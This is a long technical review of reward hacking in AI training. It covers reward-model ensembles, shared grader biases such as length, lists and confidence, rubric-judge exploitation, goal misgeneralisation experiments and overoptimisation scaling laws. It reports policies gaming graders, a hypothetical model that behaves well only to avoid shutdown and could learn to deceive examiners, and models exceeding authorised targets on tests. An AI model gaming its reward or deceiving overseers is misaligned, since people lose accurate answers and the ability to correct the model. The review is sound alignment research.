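| No further training | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Answer checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on chat with the reward model improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics with an answer checker. Answer keys and tests determine the mathematics and coding scores, so measuring those gains does not depend on another model's judgment. The reward model was less effective on some tasks, such as MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, where policies trained with it alone scored 56–58%, compared with 61–62% for those trained with a checker alone.

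The conversation results are harder to interpret, because a language model judged them and may have shared some of the reward model's biases. The policies also wrote longer answers as their training prompts became more open-ended. Length doesn't explain the whole improvement, though. On Arena-Hard, another conversation test, the chat-trained policy still scored 77.0% after an adjustment for length and formatting, compared with 62.8% for the policy trained with the answer checker. Training lasted only 60 rounds of updates. Yin and colleagues' results therefore show that a general reward model can teach useful skills across domains, but they give little evidence of how it holds up under longer training.

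### Ensembles as a test of cancelling errors

If reward models make unrelated mistakes, it should be harder for a policy to exploit several at once than to exploit one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in a simulation in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters and defined the true quality of every answer. It labelled pairs of answers, and in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then trained five much smaller reward models from the same pretrained model on the same data. The five differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples.

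The researchers combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. They first used *best-of-n sampling*, which keeps the highest-scoring of *n* answers from a policy, with *n* as high as 12,500. Ensembles improved the true quality of the chosen answers by up to about 30% over a single reward model with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, taking the mean still led to overoptimisation, but the other two, more cautious methods did not.

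Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious methods reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

Coste and colleagues' simulation favoured ensembles because it treated the large model's judgements as the truth, so a bias in that model could never count as an error. By contrast, if human raters overvalue confidence, a reward model that learns to do the same is wrong.

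Eisenstein and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpful conversation, summaries of Reddit posts, and news summaries that are consistent with their sources. The first two tasks used human preference data. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task. They could then compare ensembles of five reward models that shared a pretraining run with ensembles of five that did not.

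When a single reward model chose Reddit summaries by best-of-*n* sampling, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. In reinforcement learning, overoptimisation was most common with single reward models and rarest with separately pretrained ensembles. A language model not trained on the preference data detected more overoptimisation than the larger reward model, which was trained on the same data as the ensembles. An evaluator that shares training data with the reward models can therefore understate the gap between proxy and intended goals.

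Even the separately pretrained ensembles had flaws that averaging did not remove:

- In conversation, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post.
- News summaries trained for consistency became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that states less has fewer chances to be wrong.

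The graders of Reddit summaries all favoured longer summaries, while the graders of news summaries all favoured shorter ones. Training one policy on both tasks could therefore reduce a length bias that adding graders did not, unless the policy learned a separate length preference for each task.

### Why similar models share errors

Preference data constrains a reward model only on answers like those in the data. When training pushes a policy towards unusual answers, the score depends on how the reward model extrapolates, and that depends largely on features it learned in pretraining. Two reward models that start from the same pretrained weights begin with the same features, so they are likely to extrapolate in similar ways. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from the same pretraining run overrated one another's top choices, while models from other runs scored those choices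 markedly lower.

Changing only the random seed adds limited diversity. The five pretraining runs used the same architecture and drew on the same collection of web text, and all the fine-tuning for a task used the same examples. Reward models trained this way can share a bias. For example, they pushed policies towards lists, even though lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers and the data therefore contained no simple preference for them.

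Reward models that specialize in different tasks may make different mistakes if they are built on different base models. Merging them into one general model, which uses the same features in every domain, may turn task-specific errors into errors shared across tasks, even if average accuracy stays the same.

Later ensembles have often shared more of the network to save money. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions with several output layers on one network and versions with small sets of extra weights for each member. Both are cheaper than separate pretraining, but they keep the common foundation that limited the ensembles in *Helping or Herding?*

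Disagreement between graders can reveal some errors, but not those they all share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proved that scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. Suppose every grader adds two points to any answer that sounds confident. Their scores are the same as those accurate graders would give if confident answers were two points better. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a check of the facts.

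Afrin and Shihab also tested five reward models from three families by having them choose among 32 attempts at each of 120 school mathematics problems. Averaging the scores of all five selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single reward model did on average. None of five more elaborate ways of using the scores clearly beat the plain average. Only about 3% of the attempts were correct, so the size of the gain may not carry over to stronger models than the one that wrote them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* also found little benefit from more sophisticated voting among language-model judges. Even with access to the correct labels, established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

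Disagreement is more useful when the graders measure different things. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator to draw legible text, which it learned to do, but its pictures became noisy and unrealistic. They compared the main score with scores from two reward models for general image quality, and penalised drift only on the roughly 10% of images where the main score disagreed most with the other two. This was enough to prevent the reward hacking.

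### Biases that recur across domains

Biases in length and formatting recur in these experiments, although their direction can vary, as the short news summaries show. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a language-model judge's score as the sum of true quality, random noise and a joint bias. That bias includes preferences for long answers, for agreement with the user and for answers that claim to be high quality. The paper treats these preferences as entangled, so it is hard to correct one without disturbing the others.

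Broader training data should reduce a reward model's bias, such as a preference for long answers, only if the new examples separate the biased feature from quality. Mathematics problems can do this for length, because a short correct solution scores higher than a long wrong one when graded against an answer key. New essay ratings from people who also like long answers would reinforce the bias. The correction must also carry over to other domains. A reward model that can recognise mathematics may learn to ignore length there but still reward it in essays.

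Accuracy by domain cannot show whether this happens. A direct test would hold the amount of data constant, add domains and compare scores for answers that differ only in length, confidence, formatting or agreement with the user. The results on lists suggest that the test should include extreme answers, because a reward model can look unbiased on ordinary examples and still reward a feature once a policy exaggerates it.

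### Rubrics and common judges

For open-ended work, developers increasingly replace a general notion of quality with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria for each prompt. A medical question might have one criterion for naming the likely cause and another for saying when to seek urgent care. A language model then judges whether the answer meets each criterion. If *s<sub>k</sub>* is 1 when the judge accepts criterion *k* and 0 otherwise, and *w<sub>k</sub>* is that criterion's weight, the reward is

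*R* = Σ *w<sub>k</sub>s<sub>k</sub>* / Σ *w<sub>k</sub>*

Writing a separate rubric for each task can make some errors independent. If one rubric omits a drug interaction and another omits a side effect, no single habit exploits both omissions. But separate rubrics don't correct errors made by the judge that applies them. A judge that accepts vague statements will accept them under every rubric.

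Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They trained policies with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they counted how many of the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit were unanimously rejected by a panel of three leading models.

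With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it ranged from 15% to 21% in medicine and from 19% to 28% in science, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge continued to improve.

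The mistakes were also alike across domains. In 36% of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement. In another 35%, it credited something the answer had not stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic. These proportions hardly changed between medicine and science, between early and late training, or between the two judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes. A policy could learn the same few ways to satisfy the judge even though the rubrics differed from prompt to prompt.

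*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks this problem by grading the same answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A growing gap between their scores is a sign of reward hacking. A constant difference in strictness does not make the gap grow, but the gap would miss a growing habit that both judges overrate equally.

Rubrics can share errors even when the judge applies them well. In medicine, judges using the rubrics preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same judges assessed overall quality without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The three judges were language models, so these figures depend partly on their preferences, but all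 three agreed on the direction of the changes.

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the likely cause to the rubrics' weights. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for being correct or leaving something out carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly. Answers became longer and contained more false claims. The evidence is correlational because the researchers did not retrain the policy with rebalanced rubrics. The imbalance also appears in HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, where inclusion criteria carry 76.1% of the weight. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong, so rubrics for very different tasks may share this imbalance.

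## How varied training situations rule out wrong goals

A system can learn the wrong goal even when its grader makes no mistakes. For example, the video-game agent learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. Training can favour one goal over another only if it includes a *distinguishing situation*, where the two goals call for different behaviour and earn different rewards. More varied training is the natural remedy because it is more likely to include such situations.

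### How a situation eliminates a goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem using an assistant that learns to book flights from the past choices of a traveller, Alice. Her real preferences have weights of −1 for every unit of price, −5 for a stop and −3 for flying at night. The assistant searches for weights that reproduce her choices and finds +1 for price, −5 for a stop and +2 for night, as if she liked expensive night flights. The table shows the scores under both sets of weights for one of her past choices and for a new choice that would have exposed the mistake.

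| Choice | Flight | Score by Alice's weights | Score by the wrong weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | Price 7, non-stop, night | **−10** | **9** |
| Past | Price 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Past | Price 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| New | Price 5, non-stop, day | **−5** | 5 |
| New | Price 9, non-stop, day | −9 | **9** |

Both sets of weights pick the same flight in the past choice, and a thousand more choices like it would fit both equally well. In the new choice, Alice takes the cheaper flight, which eliminates every set of weights that rewards a high price. Her choice doesn't show whether she likes flying at night. Only a choice between a day flight and a night flight with similar prices and numbers of stops would settle that.

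Training on more situations can only shrink the set of goals that fit, and it does so only when a new situation penalises one of them. Which of the remaining goals a system learns depends on its *inductive bias*, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to favour some solutions over others.

### Coins and shields

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. They trained the coin agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels of the game CoinRun. The platforms, pits and enemies differed from level to level, but the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin. In a later version of the study, they let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, and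 it kept running right all 114 times it reached the wall.

The 100,000 levels did not correct the goal because none of them separated the coin from the right-hand end. They probably made the failure possible. Koch and colleagues list a varied training environment as a precondition for it, since an agent trained on only a few levels tends to memorise sequences of moves and fail on new ones. Variety unrelated to the goal makes a system better at pursuing whatever goal it has.

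The failure is also easy to miss if you look only at the success rate. In a replication using *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that the standard agent picked up a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, while a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right picked it up in 55.50%. The agent's success rate is therefore little evidence that it had even half learned the right goal.

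Koch and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin in a random place in 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels. The more often they moved the coin, the less often the agents ignored it in testing. A reader commenting on the researchers' summary, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), estimated from their chart that moving the coin in just 2% of levels cut this error to about a third. The reader also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the percentage rose, so some of the improvement may come from agents that failed before they could run past the coin.

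Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and varied how far the coin moved instead of how often. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. The training situations only had to make running to the end a worse strategy than going to the coin, and did not have to closely resemble the test situations.

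In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent on a 14 × 14 grid earned 1 point for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. Shields earned nothing, but a shielded agent destroyed any monster it met. The best strategy was to collect shields while monsters remained and apples afterwards. The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them on 200, so some agents never saw the later steps of an episode during training.

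Monsters were almost always present in the first 25 steps, so agents trained on short episodes had little reason to stop valuing shields. In the longer test, they often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields, which left them with fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. The reward was correct throughout, and even the agents trained on short episodes earned points for apples and never for shields. But preferring shields lowered their scores so little during training that the correct reward didn't remove the preference.

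These agents were small networks that each learned one game, but Shah and colleagues found a similar error in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten worked examples of arithmetic expressions, each with exactly two unknowns that the model had to ask the user about. When an expression had no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher often asked for the value of 6 before answering. The examples fitted the rule "always ask something first" as well as they fitted the intended rule, "ask about whatever is unknown".

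### Why average reward tolerates a rare mistake

A few distinguishing situations may not be enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when they are too rare to matter. They call one configuration of an environment, such as a single maze, a *level*. If *V*(*π*; *θ*) is the reward that policy *π* can expect on level *θ*, the policy's regret there is its shortfall from the best possible policy:

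*G*(*π*; *θ*) = max<sub>*π′*</sub> *V*(*π′*; *θ*) − *V*(*π*; *θ*)

A level is distinguishing if some policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly has a regret of more than *C* on the intended goal. On the other levels, any policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly also pursues the intended goal perfectly. Distinguishing levels make up a share *α* of the levels in training and a larger share *β* of those in deployment.

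Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average reward over the training levels, but never exactly. Suppose it stops at some policy within *ε* of the best average, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first theorem is that if *α* is no larger than *ε*, one of the policies training could stop at pursues the wrong goal perfectly and falls more than *βC* short of the best average in use. Such a policy loses nothing on the ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most *α*, which is within *ε*.

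Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese and 0 otherwise. The cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of the training mazes and somewhere else in the other 1%. After training, the cheese is outside that corner in 90% of the mazes. The table compares a mouse that always finds the cheese with one that always runs to the corner and never meets the cheese on the way.

| Policy | Average reward in training | Average reward in use | Worst regret on any maze |
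|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cheese | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Run to the corner | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1 |

If training stops within 0.02 of the best average, it can stop at either policy. The theorem shows that the wrong goal can survive, not that it will. A training algorithm biased towards visible objects might still produce a policy that finds the cheese, while one biased towards simple directions might not.

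Rare situations also offer few chances to learn. Under the procedure NVIDIA uses for its language models, 16 attempts at the same problem teach the model nothing if they all earn the same score. Suppose the corner-running mouse trained this way and found misplaced cheese by chance once in 200 attempts. About 8% of its groups of 16 attempts at distinguishing mazes would include a success. Only 1% of mazes are distinguishing, so roughly one group in 1,300 overall could teach it to stop running to the corner.

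### Minimising the worst regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied an alternative called *minimax regret*, which trains a policy to minimize its largest regret on any level, rather than to do well on average over a fixed set of levels. One can picture an adversary that picks the mazes where the current policy falls furthest short. Against a mouse that runs to the corner, the adversary would keep choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere, even if those mazes were rare to begin with.

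Their second theorem is that any policy within *ε* of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within *ε* of the best average reward in use, whatever mix of levels it meets there. The argument has three steps:

1. A policy that can see which level it is on could in principle act perfectly on every one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero.
2. A policy within *ε* of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most *ε* on every level.
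3. The situations met in use are some mixture of those levels, so average regret there cannot exceed *ε* either.

With *ε* at 0.02, the mouse must reach the cheese at least 98% of the time in every maze, which rules out the corner-runner, whose regret is 1. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose. It is also weaker when the policy cannot see the whole level, because there may be no single policy that is perfect on all levels.

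The adversary has to maximise regret rather than minimise reward. Every policy gets zero reward in a maze where the cheese is walled off, so an adversary that minimised reward would choose such mazes, and the mouse would learn nothing. Regret in these mazes is also zero, because even the best policy fails, so an adversary that maximises regret has no reason to choose them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that training against the lowest reward can leave the wrong goal in place.

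They tested the theory in three maze games and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training, which samples levels at random, needed the following shares to avoid the wrong goal:

| Game | Intended goal | Wrong goal | Share needed with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
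| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agents, but the share needed evidently depends on the game, so no single percentage is safe for every game.

Real adversaries only approximate the ideal one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two. The simpler one stored levels on which the policy's estimated regret was high and replayed them. The more flexible one also created new levels by making small changes to stored ones. In the corner game, both prevented the failure when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, while random sampling at that share still produced policies that ran to the corner. When the researchers gave the flexible adversary the exact best score for each maze, it worked in all three games even when only 0.001% of the levels were distinguishing.

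Without that help, the adversaries had to estimate the best possible score on a level from the highest score the agent had ever achieved there. In the keys and chests environment, the distinguishing levels had ten keys but only three chests, so the agent rarely scored well on them by luck. The adversary therefore underestimated the best score, which made the regret on these levels look small, and the flexible adversary did worse than random sampling. An assistant with many tasks would probably raise the same problem, because a company knows the best possible score on a coding problem with a working solution but not on an essay.

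An adversary that only replays levels also needs some distinguishing levels in the training set. When the set had none, only an adversary that could create them by changing other levels, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner, prevented the failure.

### What decides which feature an agent pursues

These experiments mixed the varied situations together, but developers often train a system on one thing after another. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what agents learn to pursue under this kind of training. Their agents learned to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross, with objects in three colours and four shapes. The target was always the same object within a stage, so an agent could not tell from the reward whether its colour or its shape mattered.

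Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of them on a second object, for 108 agents in all. They tested every agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs and 100 runs per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. The agents behaved consistently even with unfamiliar objects. A single score for each object predicted which of two the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for checking, excluding near-ties.

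Three things largely determined these preferences. One was how easily the network picked up a feature. Shape usually counted for more than colour. Crosses were the strongest feature, and black, also the colour of the walls, was the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross mostly pursued crosses, while an agent trained on a red diamond mostly pursued red things. The bias towards shape does not hold everywhere. In an earlier maze experiment by Koch and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem.

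Early preferences also tended to last. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still went for blue objects and diamonds afterwards. The second stage had contained no blue objects or diamonds, so it had never penalised the agent for pursuing them.

Finally, when the old and new targets shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and limited how much it learned to pursue the new target's other feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross pursued red more strongly, but it pursued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

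Brown and Young explain this with a simple model, in which an object's value to the agent is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises those values until the total reaches a fixed target, and features that the network learns more easily gain more. Suppose the target is 1, all the values start at zero and every feature is equally easy to learn. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond 0.5 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.5 because it is red, so training on it adds only another 0.5, split equally between red and cross. Red ends at 0.75 and cross at 0.25, whereas training on the red cross alone would have given each 0.5. Reversing the order would leave cross at 0.5 and diamond at 0.25.

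The researchers fitted the full model to these agents and 190 others that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It predicted the preferred object with about 88% accuracy, again excluding near-ties. A version based only on the final stage of training did much worse, but one that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so the set of targets mattered more than their order. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, on at most two targets, with a single type of network, so these preferences may not carry over to language models.

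The result about shared features matters most to the question of whether training on more tasks helps. Training an agent on red objects of several shapes is a good way to teach it to pursue red. But if the designers wanted it to pursue crosses, the second task strengthened the wrong feature and made the right one harder to learn.

### What variety cannot rule out

Designers can vary only the conditions they think to vary. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange Alice's meetings with friends, which she always held in restaurants. Once the pandemic began, the assistant might keep booking restaurants even if it knew that she now preferred video calls. Every training set holds countless other conditions fixed, such as peace between major powers and cheap clean water in rich countries, and adding more tasks set in the same world would not vary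 them.

A harder limit is that Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the reward is reliable on the distinguishing levels, though they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases. Their guarantee for minimax regret applies to whatever reward is used in training. If confident mistakes earn more of that reward, the theorem guarantees a system that makes them wherever they do so and earns close to the maximum.

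Varied training situations rule out a wrong goal only if the reward penalises that goal somewhere. Suppose the company with the four-task assistant wants to rule out the goal of sounding sure. It needs questions on which sounding sure and being accurate lead to different answers, such as questions that nobody can answer. The K2 Team's unanswerable questions work because only an admission of ignorance earns a reward on them. But if the company's graders are users who prefer a bluff to that admission 60% of the time, bluffing wins on about 600 of 1,000 such questions and 6,000 of 10,000. The questions still distinguish the two goals, but they rule out the intended one, and adding more strengthens the evidence for the wrong one. More questions can therefore fill in a missing situation but can't correct an error that the grading repeats across them.

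By the same reasoning, no amount of variety can rule out the goal of earning whatever the grader rewards, because training never penalises a model for successfully pursuing it.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a related limit on training a system to report its beliefs honestly. In their example, an AI receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather, including whether the sun was shining, which its developers cannot observe. An honest system would give its own best guess. A different system could work out what the developers would conclude and say that. As long as the developers' judgements are correct, both systems earn full marks, however varied the questions are. Questions the developers would get wrong do separate the two, but the feedback on those questions would favour the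 system that copies the developers' mistake.

Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee the honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Their theorem does not estimate how often training would go wrong, so an inductive bias towards honest answers could still make the honest system likely.

Shah and colleagues describe a more dangerous pair of systems that behave identically in training. One tries to do what its designers want, while the other has a different goal but behaves well because it expects them to shut it down otherwise. They suggest examining a model's internal computation, which might reveal that it is behaving well for the wrong reasons. They also warn that training a model to pass this examination could produce one that deceives the examiners too.

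## How breadth changes the pressure on each reward signal

Even when varied training cannot correct a grader's flaw, it can change how much pressure the model is under to exploit it. Spreading a fixed amount of compute over more tasks reduces the pressure from each grader, but practice on many tasks can also make a model better at finding graders' weaknesses.

### How the true score rises and falls

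*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true score changes as a language model optimises a flawed proxy for it. As in Coste and colleagues' later test of ensembles, a large reward model supplied the true scores in place of human raters, and smaller reward models trained on its choices served as proxies. The researchers optimised the language model against each proxy by either best-of-*n* sampling or reinforcement learning.

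They measured the pressure by how far the model had moved from its starting point, using the KL divergence:

KL = Σ *π*(*y*) log(*π*(*y*) / *π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*))

Here *π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) is the probability that the starting model gives answer *y*, and *π*(*y*) is the probability after optimisation. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed and large if the model now often gives answers that used to be rare. For best-of-*n* sampling it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Because the KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, *d*. Two formulas fitted the true score:

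- Best-of-*n* sampling: *d*(*a* − *b d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

The coefficient *a* determines how fast the true score climbs at first, and *b* determines how quickly the proxy stops being a good guide as the model moves away from its starting point. Larger reward models had a smaller *b*. The best-of-*n* formula, chosen using values of *n* up to 1,000, then predicted the results up to 60,000.

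With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25 in the best-of-*n* formula, the true score peaks at 1 when *d* = 2 and returns to 0 at *d* = 4. These distances correspond to keeping the best of about 150 answers and of about 24 million. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more gently, returning to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak, whatever the values of *a* and *b*.

### Spreading the same training over more tasks

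In reinforcement learning without a penalty for drifting, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Suppose a company has enough compute to take its model to *d* = 4 on one task, and divides that compute equally among several. Suppose also that each task has its own grader, that training on one task does not affect the others, and that the proxy score equals *d*. The simpler best-of-*n* curve then gives these results:

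| Tasks | *d* on each task | Proxy score per task | True score per task | Gap per task | True score summed over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 3.6 |

Adding a second task halves the pressure on the first and removes the whole loss in true score. As more tasks are added, the gap keeps narrowing, but the true score on each task also falls because the model is undertrained. With ten tasks, the gap has almost vanished, mainly because the model has barely learned any of them.

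Gao and colleagues derived a similar gain from splitting training on one task into *k* rounds, with a new reward model trained for each. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, this adds *b d* log *k* to the final true score, and the algebra is the same for the total over *k* separate tasks. The gain comes entirely from the term with *b*, which they attribute mostly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Spreading training over more tasks does not reduce the regressional form, in which high scores partly reflect lucky errors.

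The benefit disappears if the company holds compute per task constant, because all ten tasks then reach *d* = 4 and a true score of zero. It also disappears if a shared error rewards one habit on every task, because the combined pressure on that habit is about as strong as before. Heavy-tailed errors can produce a large gap even at a very small distance.

### How much pressure the data can bear

Gao and colleagues found that more training data made a reward model safer to optimise, but they found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one in September 2026. In their model, the true scores of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. If the reward model learns from *M* comparisons and the policy may move by a KL divergence of at most *K*, the gain in true score is at most

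*σ*√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

where *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. It represents how far comparisons made for one prompt carry over to others. The best of many random draws from a normal distribution lies above the average by an amount that grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and only a fraction *p* of those are any use for the prompt at hand, so the data limit how good a choice the policy can make.

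This keeps the early part of the older law, in which the true score rises in proportion to *d*, but makes the turning point depend on the data. A developer should stop when *K* is about log(*pM*), because optimising further risks exploiting the reward model's errors. More data raises this limit very slowly, and doubling the best attainable gain requires raising *pM* to its fourth power.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the source of true scores and trained much smaller proxy models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true score, compared with 80.3% for √*M*. Plain log *M* explained 99.0%, so the exact form remains uncertain. They added data by increasing the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each, so some of the improvement may come from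 variety rather than quantity. They tested best-of-*n* sampling and a way of reweighting sampled answers, but did not train a policy.

If a developer splits 300,000 comparisons evenly among ten unrelated domains, with *p* = 0.1, log(*pM*) falls from 10.3 for the full set to 8.0 for each domain. The rule therefore suggests that each domain can bear about a fifth less divergence. Splitting the training steps ten ways, however, cuts the divergence in each domain about a hundredfold. Spreading both data and compute therefore reduces the risk of overoptimisation, but spreading the data while keeping compute per task constant increases it.

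### Interference and transfer between tasks

Tasks that share a network can help or hinder one another, as happens when a reward model learns several domains. The argument so far assumes that training on one task does not affect the others.

In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot arm on 10 or 50 tasks, such as closing a door or pressing a button. They found that an ordinary network did as well as or better than existing networks with the same number of parameters that were designed to limit interference between tasks. They also counted dormant neurons, units that have almost stopped responding, as a sign that a network is losing its ability to learn. With 10 tasks, the largest networks had the most dormant neurons, but with 50 tasks there were hardly any.

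Training on more tasks therefore kept a large network able to learn, which supports the worry that breadth makes systems more capable. But each task got 2 million training steps whether agents trained on 10 tasks or 50, so the 50-task agents trained five times as long in total. The experiment doesn't show what happens when more tasks share a fixed amount of compute.

In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained agents to move around a grid and combine objects to make a required one. The agents trained on ten sets of tasks in turn, and the researchers varied how many room layouts and kinds of recipe each set contained. With greater variety, agents started each new set at about the success rate they had reached on the previous one, but they learned less that was specific to the new set. Success at the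 end of the tenth set was 0.94 with 16 layouts and 16 kinds of recipe, but only 0.81 with 256 of each. At the highest variety, success on the first set rose from 0.77 to 0.93 without further practice on it.

The pattern persisted with larger networks, a different memory design and three methods meant to help agents keep learning. Seth and colleagues conclude that training refined what the sets had in common while weakening what was particular to each. If flaws in graders behave the same way, broad training would teach fewer tricks that work on only one grader and strengthen habits that earn reward from many. Neither study tested this, because neither measured a gap between proxy and intended goals.

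### Whether abler systems cheat more

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, gave early evidence that flawed rewards can lead to worse results as agents become more capable. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulations: traffic, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and a video game. They made the agents more capable mainly by enlarging their networks, and in some cases by training them longer or giving them finer control or better information. As capability increased, the true reward fell with five of the nine flawed rewards, and with four of those it fell suddenly at a certain level of capability.

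In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Those with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the many cars on the highway at speed but left the passengers on the ramp stuck. In another test, finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward even though the proxy reward stayed about the same. But greater ability did not always hurt. In the video game, agents rewarded for surviving without shooting became better at steering, and their game scores rose too.

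These were small networks, each trained on one task. Gao and colleagues saw no such effect in language models, though they compared only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. When both were optimized against the same reward model, their true scores peaked at nearly the same distance, and the gap between proxy and true scores was almost the same.

Developers' tests from 2026 mostly show newer, abler models cheating less:

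| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeding the authorised target on difficult or impossible tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
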